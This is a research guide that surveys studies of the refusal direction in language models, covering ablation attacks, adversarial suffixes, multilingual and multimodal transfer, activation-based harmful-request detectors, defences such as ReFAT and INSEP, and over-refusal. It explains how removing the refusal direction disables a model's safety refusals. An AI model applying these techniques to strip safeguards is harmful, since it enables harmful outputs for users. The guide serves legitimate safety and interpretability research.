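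The average may also depend on a few prompts. The write-up doesn't give separate values for harmful and harmless requests. In the example above, suppose that 5% of the prompts are harmful and that both models' divergences are 0.02 on the rest. The averages are then 0.16 for the chat model and 0.02 for the ablated one, an eightfold gap that comes entirely from the harmful 5%.

A more direct test would distinguish between two ways fine-tuning could stop refusals. The uncensored model may no longer produce a signal along the refusal direction, or it may still produce one that no longer affects later layers. In the first case, harmful requests should produce a low component along the direction, and adding the direction should bring refusals back. In the second, the component should be normal, and adding more of the direction should have little effect.

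Kalupahana and colleagues compared only the first token because sampled replies soon differ. A researcher could avoid this problem by feeding every model the same reply text and computing the divergence at each token.

#### What else differed

In an extension they call exploratory, they looked for differences between the chat model and the uncensored model other than refusal. For a large set of general prompts, they subtracted the uncensored model's layer-19 activation from the chat model's, then subtracted the refusal direction. Principal component analysis of the results showed that most of the variation lay along one component. Short, simple prompts such as "Name two health benefits of eating apples" scored high on it, and complex tasks scored low.

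If they subtracted the same refusal vector for every prompt, the components didn't change, because the analysis normally subtracts the average anyway. Projecting the refusal direction out of each difference would exclude refusal properly.

They then added the component at strengths from −10 to 10 on 20 prompts and measured reply length. At +10, replies to the simple prompts became longer. The length of replies to the complex prompts showed little correlation with strength, and negative strengths did not shorten replies. Kalupahana and colleagues suggest that the component can delay the end of a reply but cannot bring it forward. However, they did not test random directions as a control, and strong steering in any direction might make replies longer. They propose measuring the probability of the end-of-reply token instead, which would be more sensitive than length.

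### Compressed and specialised models

Compression reduces the memory or compute needed to run a model, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing the weights with less precision (quantisation). *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) applied both methods to Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed version. The layer or token position that gave the best direction changed in four of the five pruned models but in none of the four quantised ones.

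They conclude that a change in the refusal direction is associated with a loss of safety, but their figures support this only weakly. One pruned Llama-3 kept the same layer and token for its refusal direction, yet the success rate of adversarial-suffix attacks rose from 1% to 13%. In another, the layer changed, but the rate rose only to 4%.

A new best layer may also mean little if several candidates worked almost equally well. Applying the original model's direction to the compressed model would show whether the mechanism had changed. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) ran a similar test on a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on medical data. Building the original direction into the weights at the fine-tuned model's best layer lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 31% to 4%, so the original direction was still useful.

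### Other languages

If a model represents refusal independently of language, a direction from English prompts should also control refusal in Thai, whereas transfer should mostly fail if each language has its own direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) by translating the 2024 prompts into 13 languages. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language in which the models normally refuse. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

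Their comparison on Llama 3.1 8B used a stronger control than random vectors. Ablating the chosen English direction left refusal at 2%. Ablating two other difference-in-means candidates left it at 100% and 55%, and both ablations reduced general ability more. So not every vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts had the same effect on refusal.

Yoruba was an exception. The models already answered 57–83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and a direction extracted from it transferred poorly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested whether the same is true of other languages with little training data. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

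With such different baselines, raw compliance rates are misleading. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining gap each ablation closed:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, about 81% of the possible increase. The Bashkir direction lowered it from the same baseline to 72.2%, which gives a Δ of −1.30. Because Δ divides the change by the possible increase, a moderate change produces an extreme value when the baseline is close to 100%, so a project should report the raw rates too.

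Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any of the languages tested. That is too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, closing 63% of the gap. The choice of layer may also explain the weak results. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more similar at layers 35–40. Difference-in-means directions from those layers might transfer better.

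Translation can also change what a prompt asks. In one example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, an English instruction beginning "Create" became an incomplete infinitive phrase in German. If a translation makes a harmful request harmless or unintelligible, answering it isn't a failure to refuse. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations but is not a native speaker of any of the three languages tested. Ideally, native speakers would label each translated prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing the model's reply. The scoring needs checking too, because Wang, Wang and colleagues translated the replies back into English before classifying them.

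### Images, speech and video

Researchers can also test whether a harmful request activates the same refusal direction when the user shows or speaks it instead of typing it, using models that accept several kinds of input. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted 520 harmful text requests into pictures of the text, synthetic speech and video slides. They also split requests between inputs, for example by asking in text about a word that appeared only in an image.

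Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of requests made through a single input type, but about 75% of those split between two. The refusal vectors for image, audio and video had cosine similarities of 0.90–0.97 with the text vector. The vectors for combinations were less similar, at 0.73–0.86, and 45–72% as long. The researchers attribute the weaker refusal signal mostly to the shorter vectors.

One principal component explained about 80% of the variance between the seven refusal vectors, but it mostly separated long vectors from short ones. It also leaves out the part that all the vectors share, because the average was removed, so it isn't direct evidence of a shared refusal direction. The cosine similarities are better evidence. They suggest that refusal uses much the same direction for every input type, but that the signal is weaker when the model has to combine two inputs. *Harnessing Textual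 Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses directions from text to make multimodal models safer.

The split requests also require the model to work out what the image adds. A learner could first ask the model to restate each request, then analyse only the requests it understood.

### Models that reason before answering

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before its reply might only express a decision already present at the end of the prompt, or it might help to determine whether the model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that it refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied the reasoning:

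| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original text, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Newly written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48% |

The last row is good evidence that the reasoning text affects refusal, because the model's activations were not steered while it answered. The 70% is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't report a result for removing the reasoning without steering, and removing it may have weakened refusal by itself. They also report the best result across layers on the test prompts, which probably overstates the rates somewhat.

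They conclude that refusal in reasoning models depends on more than a single direction. But an ordinary chat model might also resist steering if its reply began with several sentences explaining why it should refuse. Testing the non-reasoning Llama with such a fixed opening would show whether the effect is specific to reasoning models. One direction can still be enough when the model writes its reasoning freely, as *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found in Qwen3-14B.

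Keyword scoring is especially unreliable here. It recognised only 36% of the refusals that Yang and colleagues had identified by hand.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its MLP with a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Refusal could depend on a few specialised experts or on contributions from many. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Subtracting the ordinary refusal vector made the models answer 66–94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt.

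They then used vectors computed from the output of one expert. These vectors achieved 78% of the full vector's success rate on average when they could be taken from any layer and token position, and 54% when taken from the full vector's own layer and position.

These percentages include requests that the models answered without any steering. Mixtral, for example, answered 46% of harmful requests at baseline without a system prompt. Intervening on a single expert at the fixed location gave about 45%, which counts as 49% of the full vector's success even though the intervention had no effect. Measured by the increase over baseline, the averages fall to about 73% and 45%. One expert can still have a large effect, but no single expert at the fixed location had any effect in Mixtral.

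Earlier work identified "safety experts" as the experts that the router chooses more often for harmful prompts. Marbut and colleagues found that this difference in routing hardly predicted how well an expert's vector controlled refusal. Safety experts gave significantly better vectors than randomly chosen experts only in GPT-OSS. A project on these models should therefore test experts by intervention rather than rely on routing frequency alone.

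### Comparing directions between models

Researchers can use cosine similarity to compare refusal directions in a model and its fine-tuned or compressed versions, because they all start from the same weights. Both vectors should still come from the same layer and an equivalent token. The last template token may be a line break in one model and the end of the word "assistant" in another, so matching tokens by position number can compare different stages of processing.

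The cosine between refusal directions from separately trained models has no clear meaning, because coordinate 1 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 1 in another. Two models could use their refusal directions in exactly the same way while one represents refusal as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1), which gives a cosine of zero. If their activations have different numbers of coordinates, the cosine is undefined.

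The simplest alternative is to compare behaviour, such as how much refusal falls when ablation reduces general ability by the same amount in each model. To compare the vectors themselves, a learner can run both models on the same ordinary prompts, fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, and test the mapped refusal direction by intervening with it in the second model. The prompts used for fitting should not include data from the refusal experiment, or the map may only match harmful prompts with harmful prompts.

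A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to learn a shared set of features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used one to compare models with different architectures and found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing copyright requests. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that features that seem to exist only in a chat model may also be present in its base model. A learner who uses a crosscoder to find a refusal feature that seems new should therefore look for it directly in the base model's activations before crediting it to safety training.

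## Using the direction to detect harmful requests or reduce needless refusals

A learner who has extracted a refusal or harmfulness direction can use it in three practical ways. They can measure incoming requests along it and block those that score high, remove it during training so that the model learns to refuse without it, or weaken part of it when the model refuses harmless requests. All three are easy to build but harder to justify, because each has to beat a simple alternative. Detection has to beat an existing safety classifier and the model's own refusals, removal during training has to beat ordinary refusal training, and weakening the direction has to beat making the model refuse a little less overall.

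### From a projection to a detector

For an activation h and a direction r of length one, a detector computes r·h and flags the request if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose r·h averages 1 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones, and a threshold of 3 separates most of them. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. A write-up therefore needs to report both the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests flagged.

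The share of harmless requests wrongly flagged often matters more than the share of harmful requests caught, because most traffic is harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones flags about 11 of every 1,000 requests, and only about 1 of those 11 is harmful. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

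A test on 100 harmless prompts can't show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Even if it flags none of the 100, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with none flagged.

Wrong flags do less harm if they only trigger a second, slower check. If that check removes nine in ten of the wrong flags, about two flags remain per 1,000 requests, and one of them is correct. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

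### Latent Guard on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on their evidence for a separate harmfulness direction. It flags a request if the request's harmfulness score, averaged over all layers, is above zero. The score uses harmful and harmless centres computed from only 100 examples each, and the chat model already computes the activations, so the detector adds almost no computation.

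Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentage classified correctly by Latent Guard, then by Llama Guard 3:

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
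| Harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. Only the last row contains harmless requests. Latent Guard wrongly flagged between 0% and 21.5% of these, while Llama Guard 3 flagged between 15.6% and 50%.

However, the test prompts resemble the prompts used to compute the centres. The refused harmless requests come from XSTest, which also supplied some of the examples for the harmless centre. The answered harmful requests come from Sorry-Bench, and the pool of examples for the harmful centre included other Sorry-Bench requests.

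The paper's appendix has a harder test on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot:

| Detector | Unsafe prompts flagged (%) | Safe prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2 | 7.4 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 31.7 | 16.5 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 34.0 | 19.9 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 72.7 | 64.7 |

The Llama 2 version never did worse than Llama Guard 3 in the first comparison, but here it flags safe prompts almost as often as unsafe ones. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the Llama 3 version would flag about 165 of every 1,000 requests and still miss the harmful one two times in three.

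Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrow set of examples used to compute the centres. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20–51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples (such as 50) from the category being tested raised this to 83–95%. But many items in the dataset are opinions or posts rather than requests, so the new examples may have moved the harmful centre towards that style of writing. These results cover only harmful texts. Testing harmless posts would show whether the detector now flags them as well.

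Other detectors have the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained classifiers on activations to recognise malicious prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026).

A fair follow-up would take its test prompts from datasets that weren't used to build the detector. It would also set both detectors to wrongly flag the same share of harmless prompts, say 1%, before comparing how many harmful ones they catch. Otherwise, one detector can seem better just because it flags more prompts overall.

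### The Falcon3 probe

A learner's project, *Refusal-Direction Abliteration in Falcon3-1B-Instruct* (2026), ablated the refusal direction in a small chat model, then built a detector to block the harmful requests that the ablated model would answer. Ablation raised the number of harmful prompts answered from 2 to 94 in 100. With the detector in front of the model, the system blocked 99 in 100.

The detector runs on a second, unmodified copy of the model. Its two stages follow the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. The first stage reads 36 activation coordinates at the last prompt token, six from each of the last six layers. The author chose the coordinates whose values differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread of those values. If the pattern looks suspicious, the second stage prompts the model to answer "block" or "pass".

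The first stage alone correctly classified 199 of 200 test prompts (99.5%). A version that used all 38,912 coordinates did no better, so a few coordinates were enough for these prompts. The author does not report how many harmless prompts the two stages together blocked. Even if they blocked none, 100 harmless test prompts would be too few to resolve the base-rate problem.

The author describes the test prompts as out-of-distribution, but they are just held-out prompts from the same two datasets as the training prompts. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* also exceeded 98% in this setting. The author acknowledges that the project didn't test prompts designed to evade the detector and that no human checked the model judge's verdicts.

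The most important baseline is the unmodified model, which already refused 98 of the 100 harmful prompts. Since the detector needs an unmodified copy anyway, a simpler system could send each request to that copy and block whatever it refuses. The detector blocks one more prompt, which could easily be chance. Its main advantage is speed, since it took about 60% less time on average than the original model took to write its refusals. But a system could also measure the probability of a refusal at the first token of the reply, without generating the rest. The project would have to beat this method to show that the 36 coordinates are useful.

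A detector is most useful when it catches harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. Karne's results on Gemma-4-31B suggest that this is difficult, since answered requests scored much lower along the harmfulness direction than refused ones. A learner should therefore report the catch rate separately for requests the model answers. A detector also protects a service only if the operator controls the computer running the model, because someone who can ablate a downloaded model can leave the detector out.

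### Training the model to refuse without the direction

In refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was missing. Their restoration test had suggested that jailbreak prompts work largely by lowering the component along it. Removing the direction could therefore stand in for an attack, without a costly search for prompts that work. The training loss has three parts:

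loss = p·L(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − p)·L(refusal, direction present) + L(helpful answer)

L is low when the model gives the desired reply a high probability, and p is the share of harmful requests processed without the direction. The last part uses harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Because training changes the activations, Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Each step took an average of 1.5 forward passes, compared with 2,566 for a method that searches for adversarial suffixes during training.

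The right baseline is refusal training on the same data with the direction left in place (p = 0). All figures are percentages:

| Model and training | Suffix attacks that succeed | Ablation attacks that succeed | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 65.9 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 65.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 65.2 |
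| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 58.9 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 58.2 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 44.2 | 88.4 | 52.4 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 18.8 | 88.7 | 52.4 |

ReFAT was clearly better than refusal training against both attacks, with no measurable extra loss of ability. The over-refusal result is weaker evidence, because Yu and colleagues put 150 XSTest prompts into the training data and tested on 100 others from the same set. They also found that some suffixes that made the model reply in another language or in an under-represented English dialect still worked. This may be because the direction came from standard English instructions.

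#### Later defences and retests

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) developed the idea into DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random and trains the model to recover when its reply starts harmfully. On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction too rarely left the model weakly protected, and removing it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to give a model several refusal mechanisms. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. Averaged over five models and six types of jailbreak prompt, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.25% for DeepRefusal. The rate for latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations without targeting the refusal direction, was 2.1%,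 not significantly different from that of the new method.

Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of benign prompts, but this average includes ordinary instructions, which almost every model answers. On XSTest alone, their average was 79.6%, compared with 92.4% for the original models and 59.6% for DeepRefusal. The training data again included XSTest prompts.

Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B model raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. This is a mild test, because the final round of training prepares the model for this condition. An attacker would compute a new direction on the finished model.

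Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran such attacks on seven defences, including ReFAT, across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edited the model's weights to remove refusal, and the fifth supplied a compliant opening to the reply. They combined the results into one score:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

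Directness is the share of replies that answer the question asked. Taking the minimum prevents a high value on one measure from hiding a failure on another. For example, latent adversarial training on Llama 3.2 1B reduced harm to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of borderline harmless prompts, and it scored only 0.087.

ReFAT averaged 0.391, below the undefended models' 0.469, and did worse than no defence on five of the eight models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered harm under ordinary ablation only from 0.80 to 0.73, while harm from the supplied opening rose from 0.10 to 0.53. The replies remained coherent, so the low score came from weak protection rather than a damaged model.

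This seriously challenges the 2024 result but doesn't directly refute it. Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves, at its default settings, to compare it with their own defence. Coalson and Hong had left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. ReFAT did improve the score on Mistral 7B, from 0.251 to 0.373. To settle the matter, a learner could retrain Llama 3 8B, one of the original models, and test it with both the old ablation and a newly computed direction.

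INSEP, the new defence, trains the model so that harmful and harmless activations overlap along the difference in means while its replies stay the same. An attacker who computes the difference in means finds little of use. INSEP averaged 0.799, the highest of the seven. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who use gradients to search for a direction on the defended model, and most of the attackers' prompts overlapped with INSEP's training data. INSEP probably also conflicts with detection, since a detector that uses this direction needs the separation that INSEP removes.

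A less demanding project is to vary the wording of refusals in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* links the fragility of refusal in OLMo-2 1B to repetitive openings, which concentrate what the model learns in a few directions. In its experiments, more varied openings made refusal harder to ablate. The model is small and only the data changes, so this is among the more manageable training projects for a learner.

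### Separating false refusals from true ones

Models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Ablating the refusal direction would stop these refusals along with the necessary ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, therefore looked for a direction specific to false refusals. They computed two differences in means, both relative to ordinary harmless requests. The true-refusal direction v came from harmful requests, and the false-refusal vector w came from harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. To get a new vector w′, they subtracted from w its component along v, as directional ablation does with an activation.

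The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered after each ablation. The harmless requests come from the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

| Ablated direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| True refusal, v | 93.0 | 100 |
| False refusal, w | 46.1 | 100 |
| False refusal without its overlap, w′ | 3.1 | 65.6 |

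The subtraction is essential because w alone contains much of what makes the model refuse harmful requests. Across five models, ablating w′ added 13 to 51 percentage points to the share of OR-Bench requests answered. It added at most two points to the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests answered, and changed MMLU accuracy by less than one point.

Since w′ is perpendicular to v, ablating it leaves the component along v unchanged at that layer. The false refusals must therefore depend partly on something other than that component, perhaps alarming words that later layers turn into a refusal signal. A learner could check this by ablating w′ and measuring the component along v at every later layer, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting only part of the overlap with v, which makes the model answer more of the ambiguous requests.

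#### A recent case with emotional requests

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, studied harmless requests that open with a statement of the user's feelings. The added statement raised refusals from 17.19% to 21.35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.25% to 22.91% in Qwen3 8B. They took the 32 sparse autoencoder features most similar to a refusal direction and measured how much the emotional wording changed them on average. They then subtracted that change, multiplied by 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, at the last prompt token. The results on emotional requests, in percent, were:

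| Method | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.35 | 0.00 | 22.91 | 0.52 |
| Ablating a refusal direction | 26.05 | 3.65 | 11.46 | 2.08 |
| AdaCD, which adjusts token probabilities | 8.33 | 4.69 | 10.94 | 1.04 |
| EmoRSS | 7.29 | 0.00 | 7.29 | 2.08 |

The replies also became more useful. Of 128 harmless emotional requests, Llama gave substantive answers to 112, up from 98, and Qwen to 119, up from 110. The side effects were worse on Qwen, where MMLU accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.5%. Qwen's increase in harmful answers came entirely from HarmBench, where the rate rose from 1.56% to 6.25%.

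Miao and colleagues describe the method as reversing the shift that emotion causes, but on Llama it lowered the refusal rate far below the 17.19% for the same requests without emotional wording. Subtracting the measured change at its actual size lowered refusals only to 18.75%. At 20 times that size, the vector probably weakens refusal of harmless requests in general. One could test this by applying it to the versions without emotional wording.

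The ablation baseline is suspect because Llama 3.1 8B answered under 4% of harmful requests, whereas ablating the refusal direction normally makes it answer nearly all of them, as the BlueDot participant found. The same paper includes a fairer comparison, which steers Llama along a single direction at matched strength. Llama still refused 17.19% of harmless requests in that test. It answered no harmful requests with either single-direction steering or EmoRSS, so the single direction might have matched EmoRSS at a higher strength. A follow-up should run each method at several strengths and compare needless refusals at settings where Llama answers the same share of harmful requests.

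## Telling a new question from one already answered

Almost every extension covered so far has at least one published answer, so a learner who wants something new has to work out which part of a topic is still open. Counting papers doesn't help much, because three good papers can settle a question that twenty repeats of one weak experiment would leave open.

A question is saturated when experiments with several different designs have given the same answer, and another run would be expected to do the same. It is crowded but disputed when many researchers have worked on it but their results conflict or can't distinguish between competing explanations. It is unexamined when nobody has run a test that could answer it.

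Ten replications that all use the 2024 prompts, a difference in means, and keyword scoring share the same weaknesses, so they count as roughly one design. The label "answered" also applies to a specific claim rather than a topic. For example, researchers agree that Llama 3 8B has a refusal direction, but they disagree about whether ablating a second direction removes more refusals from larger models.

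One can put a rough number on surprise. If a learner gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability p, the information they can expect from the experiment, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A learner who is 98% sure that ablation will work on one more chat model can expect 0.14 bits of information from testing it. If they are only 60% sure of the outcome, they can expect 0.97 bits, about seven times as much. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down in advance lets the learner spot a project whose result they already know.

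A surprising result in a saturated project is also hard to believe. Suppose that 2% of chat models have no refusal direction, and that a learner's code has a 10% chance of containing a bug that hides one. If the experiment finds no direction, the probability that the model really lacks one is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, so most such results would be caused by bugs.

### A procedure for checking novelty

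The first step is to state the expected finding in one sentence that names the models, the methods and the measure. For example, "Ablating three directions stops more refusals in Qwen3 8B than ablating the best single direction, with no extra loss of MMLU accuracy" is specific enough to search for, unlike the vaguer "Refusal is multidimensional."

The second step is to search by method, by question and by result, because authors use different words for the same idea. For a project on removing several directions, the three searches lead to different places:

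- The method, "iterative nullspace projection", leads to *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026). Its title doesn't mention refusal, which is one of the six personas it studies.
- The question, "does refusal occupy a subspace?", leads to *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, a LessWrong post that a search limited to papers would miss.
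- The result, "one direction is enough", leads to Wang and colleagues, who call the subject steering dimensionality.

At least one search should cover only the latest six months. At least 15 papers on refusal inside language models appeared from June to November 2026, and a literature review written that spring would contain none of them.

The third step is to check the papers that cite the two nearest papers. A paper that answers the learner's question will probably cite one of them, and they have far fewer citations than the 2024 paper. That paper is a poor starting point because it has more than 400, according to Neel Nanda, who supervised it. Papers only a few weeks old may not yet appear in citation indexes, so this step can't replace the search by date.

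The fourth step is to read the limitations of the newest relevant paper, including its appendices. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests how models handle encoded prompts, describes in an appendix an analysis of the model's internals that the researchers withdrew because their evidence was only correlational. They wanted to know whether a change in refusal meant that the model no longer represented the harm, or that it still represented the harm but no longer used that information to refuse. According to the paper, the first problem would call for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between harm and refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two, so the question is still open.

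Someone may already be working on a question that a paper lists as future work. Winninger, for example, writes that more work is planned on how the subspaces found by different methods relate. A researcher can find out whether someone has started by sending a short email, and Nanda recommends writing to a paper's first author rather than its most senior one.

The last step is to write down which result would change whose mind. A reader persuaded by Winninger expects joint ablation of extra directions to do better in larger models, while a reader persuaded by Wang and colleagues expects little gain. If both could explain that result equally well, the experiment won't help settle their disagreement.

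An appendix in Kwon lists every control run against a main result and gives each a verdict: passed, null, retracted, or demoted, which means that a dramatic claim was reduced to a modest one. One demoted claim was that a single direction captures the decision to refuse. A classifier that used the full activation scored about 0.85, while the best single direction scored at most 0.73. A learner can use the same format to write down the claims and controls before running anything, leaving the verdicts blank.

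### Checking one novelty claim

In March 2026, Rocchetti wrote that no prior work had systematically compared single-direction methods with "multi-dimensional concept erasure (INLP)" on refusal, across several model families and with matched evaluation. INLP stands for iterative nullspace projection. The brackets leave it unclear whether Rocchetti meant only INLP or was giving it as one example of a method that removes several directions.

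Read broadly, the claim was already false. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues had compared one direction with several in three model families, and Piras and colleagues had made a similar comparison. *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, also online before March 2026, is closer to Rocchetti's method because it used trained classifiers. Its directions had cosine similarities as low as 0.3 with the difference in means, and it reported that ablating several directions removed refusals that ablating a single one no longer removed.

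A claim to be the first to use concept erasure in model safety research would also fail, because *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE, a related method that Rocchetti planned to try next. But that paper erased the distinction between political and non-political content, so it doesn't rule out a claim to be the first to erase refusal. A search for INLP would also turn up *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025), which mentions the method as related work.

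It seems that, by March 2026, nobody had published a comparison of INLP with difference-in-means interventions for controlling refusal in several chat models under the same metrics. A search can miss papers, so even this narrow claim needs "to our knowledge". The comparison is still worth running, because if refusal had several linear parts, INLP had a good chance of removing them all.

Nobody else can make that claim now, because Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) published the comparison in June in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*. They had also tried one of the next steps proposed in March, removing only the first few INLP directions. This preserved most of the effect on refusal, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. A learner who started on that idea in July after reading the March write-up would have repeated a finished experiment.

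The paper also changed two of the March results. Flipping the activations, which had worked inconsistently, now suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means. The full projection, which had generally worked, was now consistently weaker. A literature check should therefore look for a later version of each nearest work. The paper leaves open a new question, whether a model encodes the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. It raises this possibility because the projection moved activations to a region between the harmful and harmless groups, while flipping moved them into the opposite group.

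In October, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* reported INLP subspaces for refusal with 22 dimensions in Llama 3 8B and 26 in Qwen2.5 7B, both at layer 20. These figures count the directions removed before a classifier's accuracy fell to chance, not the directions that control refusal. The method also found 22 dimensions for emoji use in Llama.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) shows how to word a claim of novelty. Young claims only to have made the first independent comparison of two families of refusal-removal methods across model releases. The paper names the closest earlier evidence, lists how the new study differs from it, and states that the results for one of the two families come from a single run per model.

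### What the latest work adds to each verdict

Another plain replication would add little. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues again found that one direction was sufficient for safety refusals. A new sample of prompts is unlikely to change the result, because Joad and colleagues got nearly the same refusal directions from different samples.

It is still disputed whether newer safety training is harder to remove. Young compared five pairs of older and newer model releases on 972 harmful prompts. With refusal directions removed, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above it. Only OLMo's increase clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Gemma's increase came from malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled, and it reversed on public prompt sets.

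*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found another difference between model families. It measured how safety training changes activations on harmful prompts beyond the change it causes on all prompts. Averaged over layers, the main direction of this extra change had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B. The similarity reached 0.80 in Qwen's best layer, so averaging could explain part of the gap.

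Testing a different architecture is more informative than testing another transformer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The method used one direction to detect harmful requests and another to strengthen refusal when the detector responded. This lowered the success rate of machine-optimised attack suffixes from 22% to 6% on 100 prompts. The refusal direction had to come from a layer's own output, because the usual estimate from the residual stream failed.

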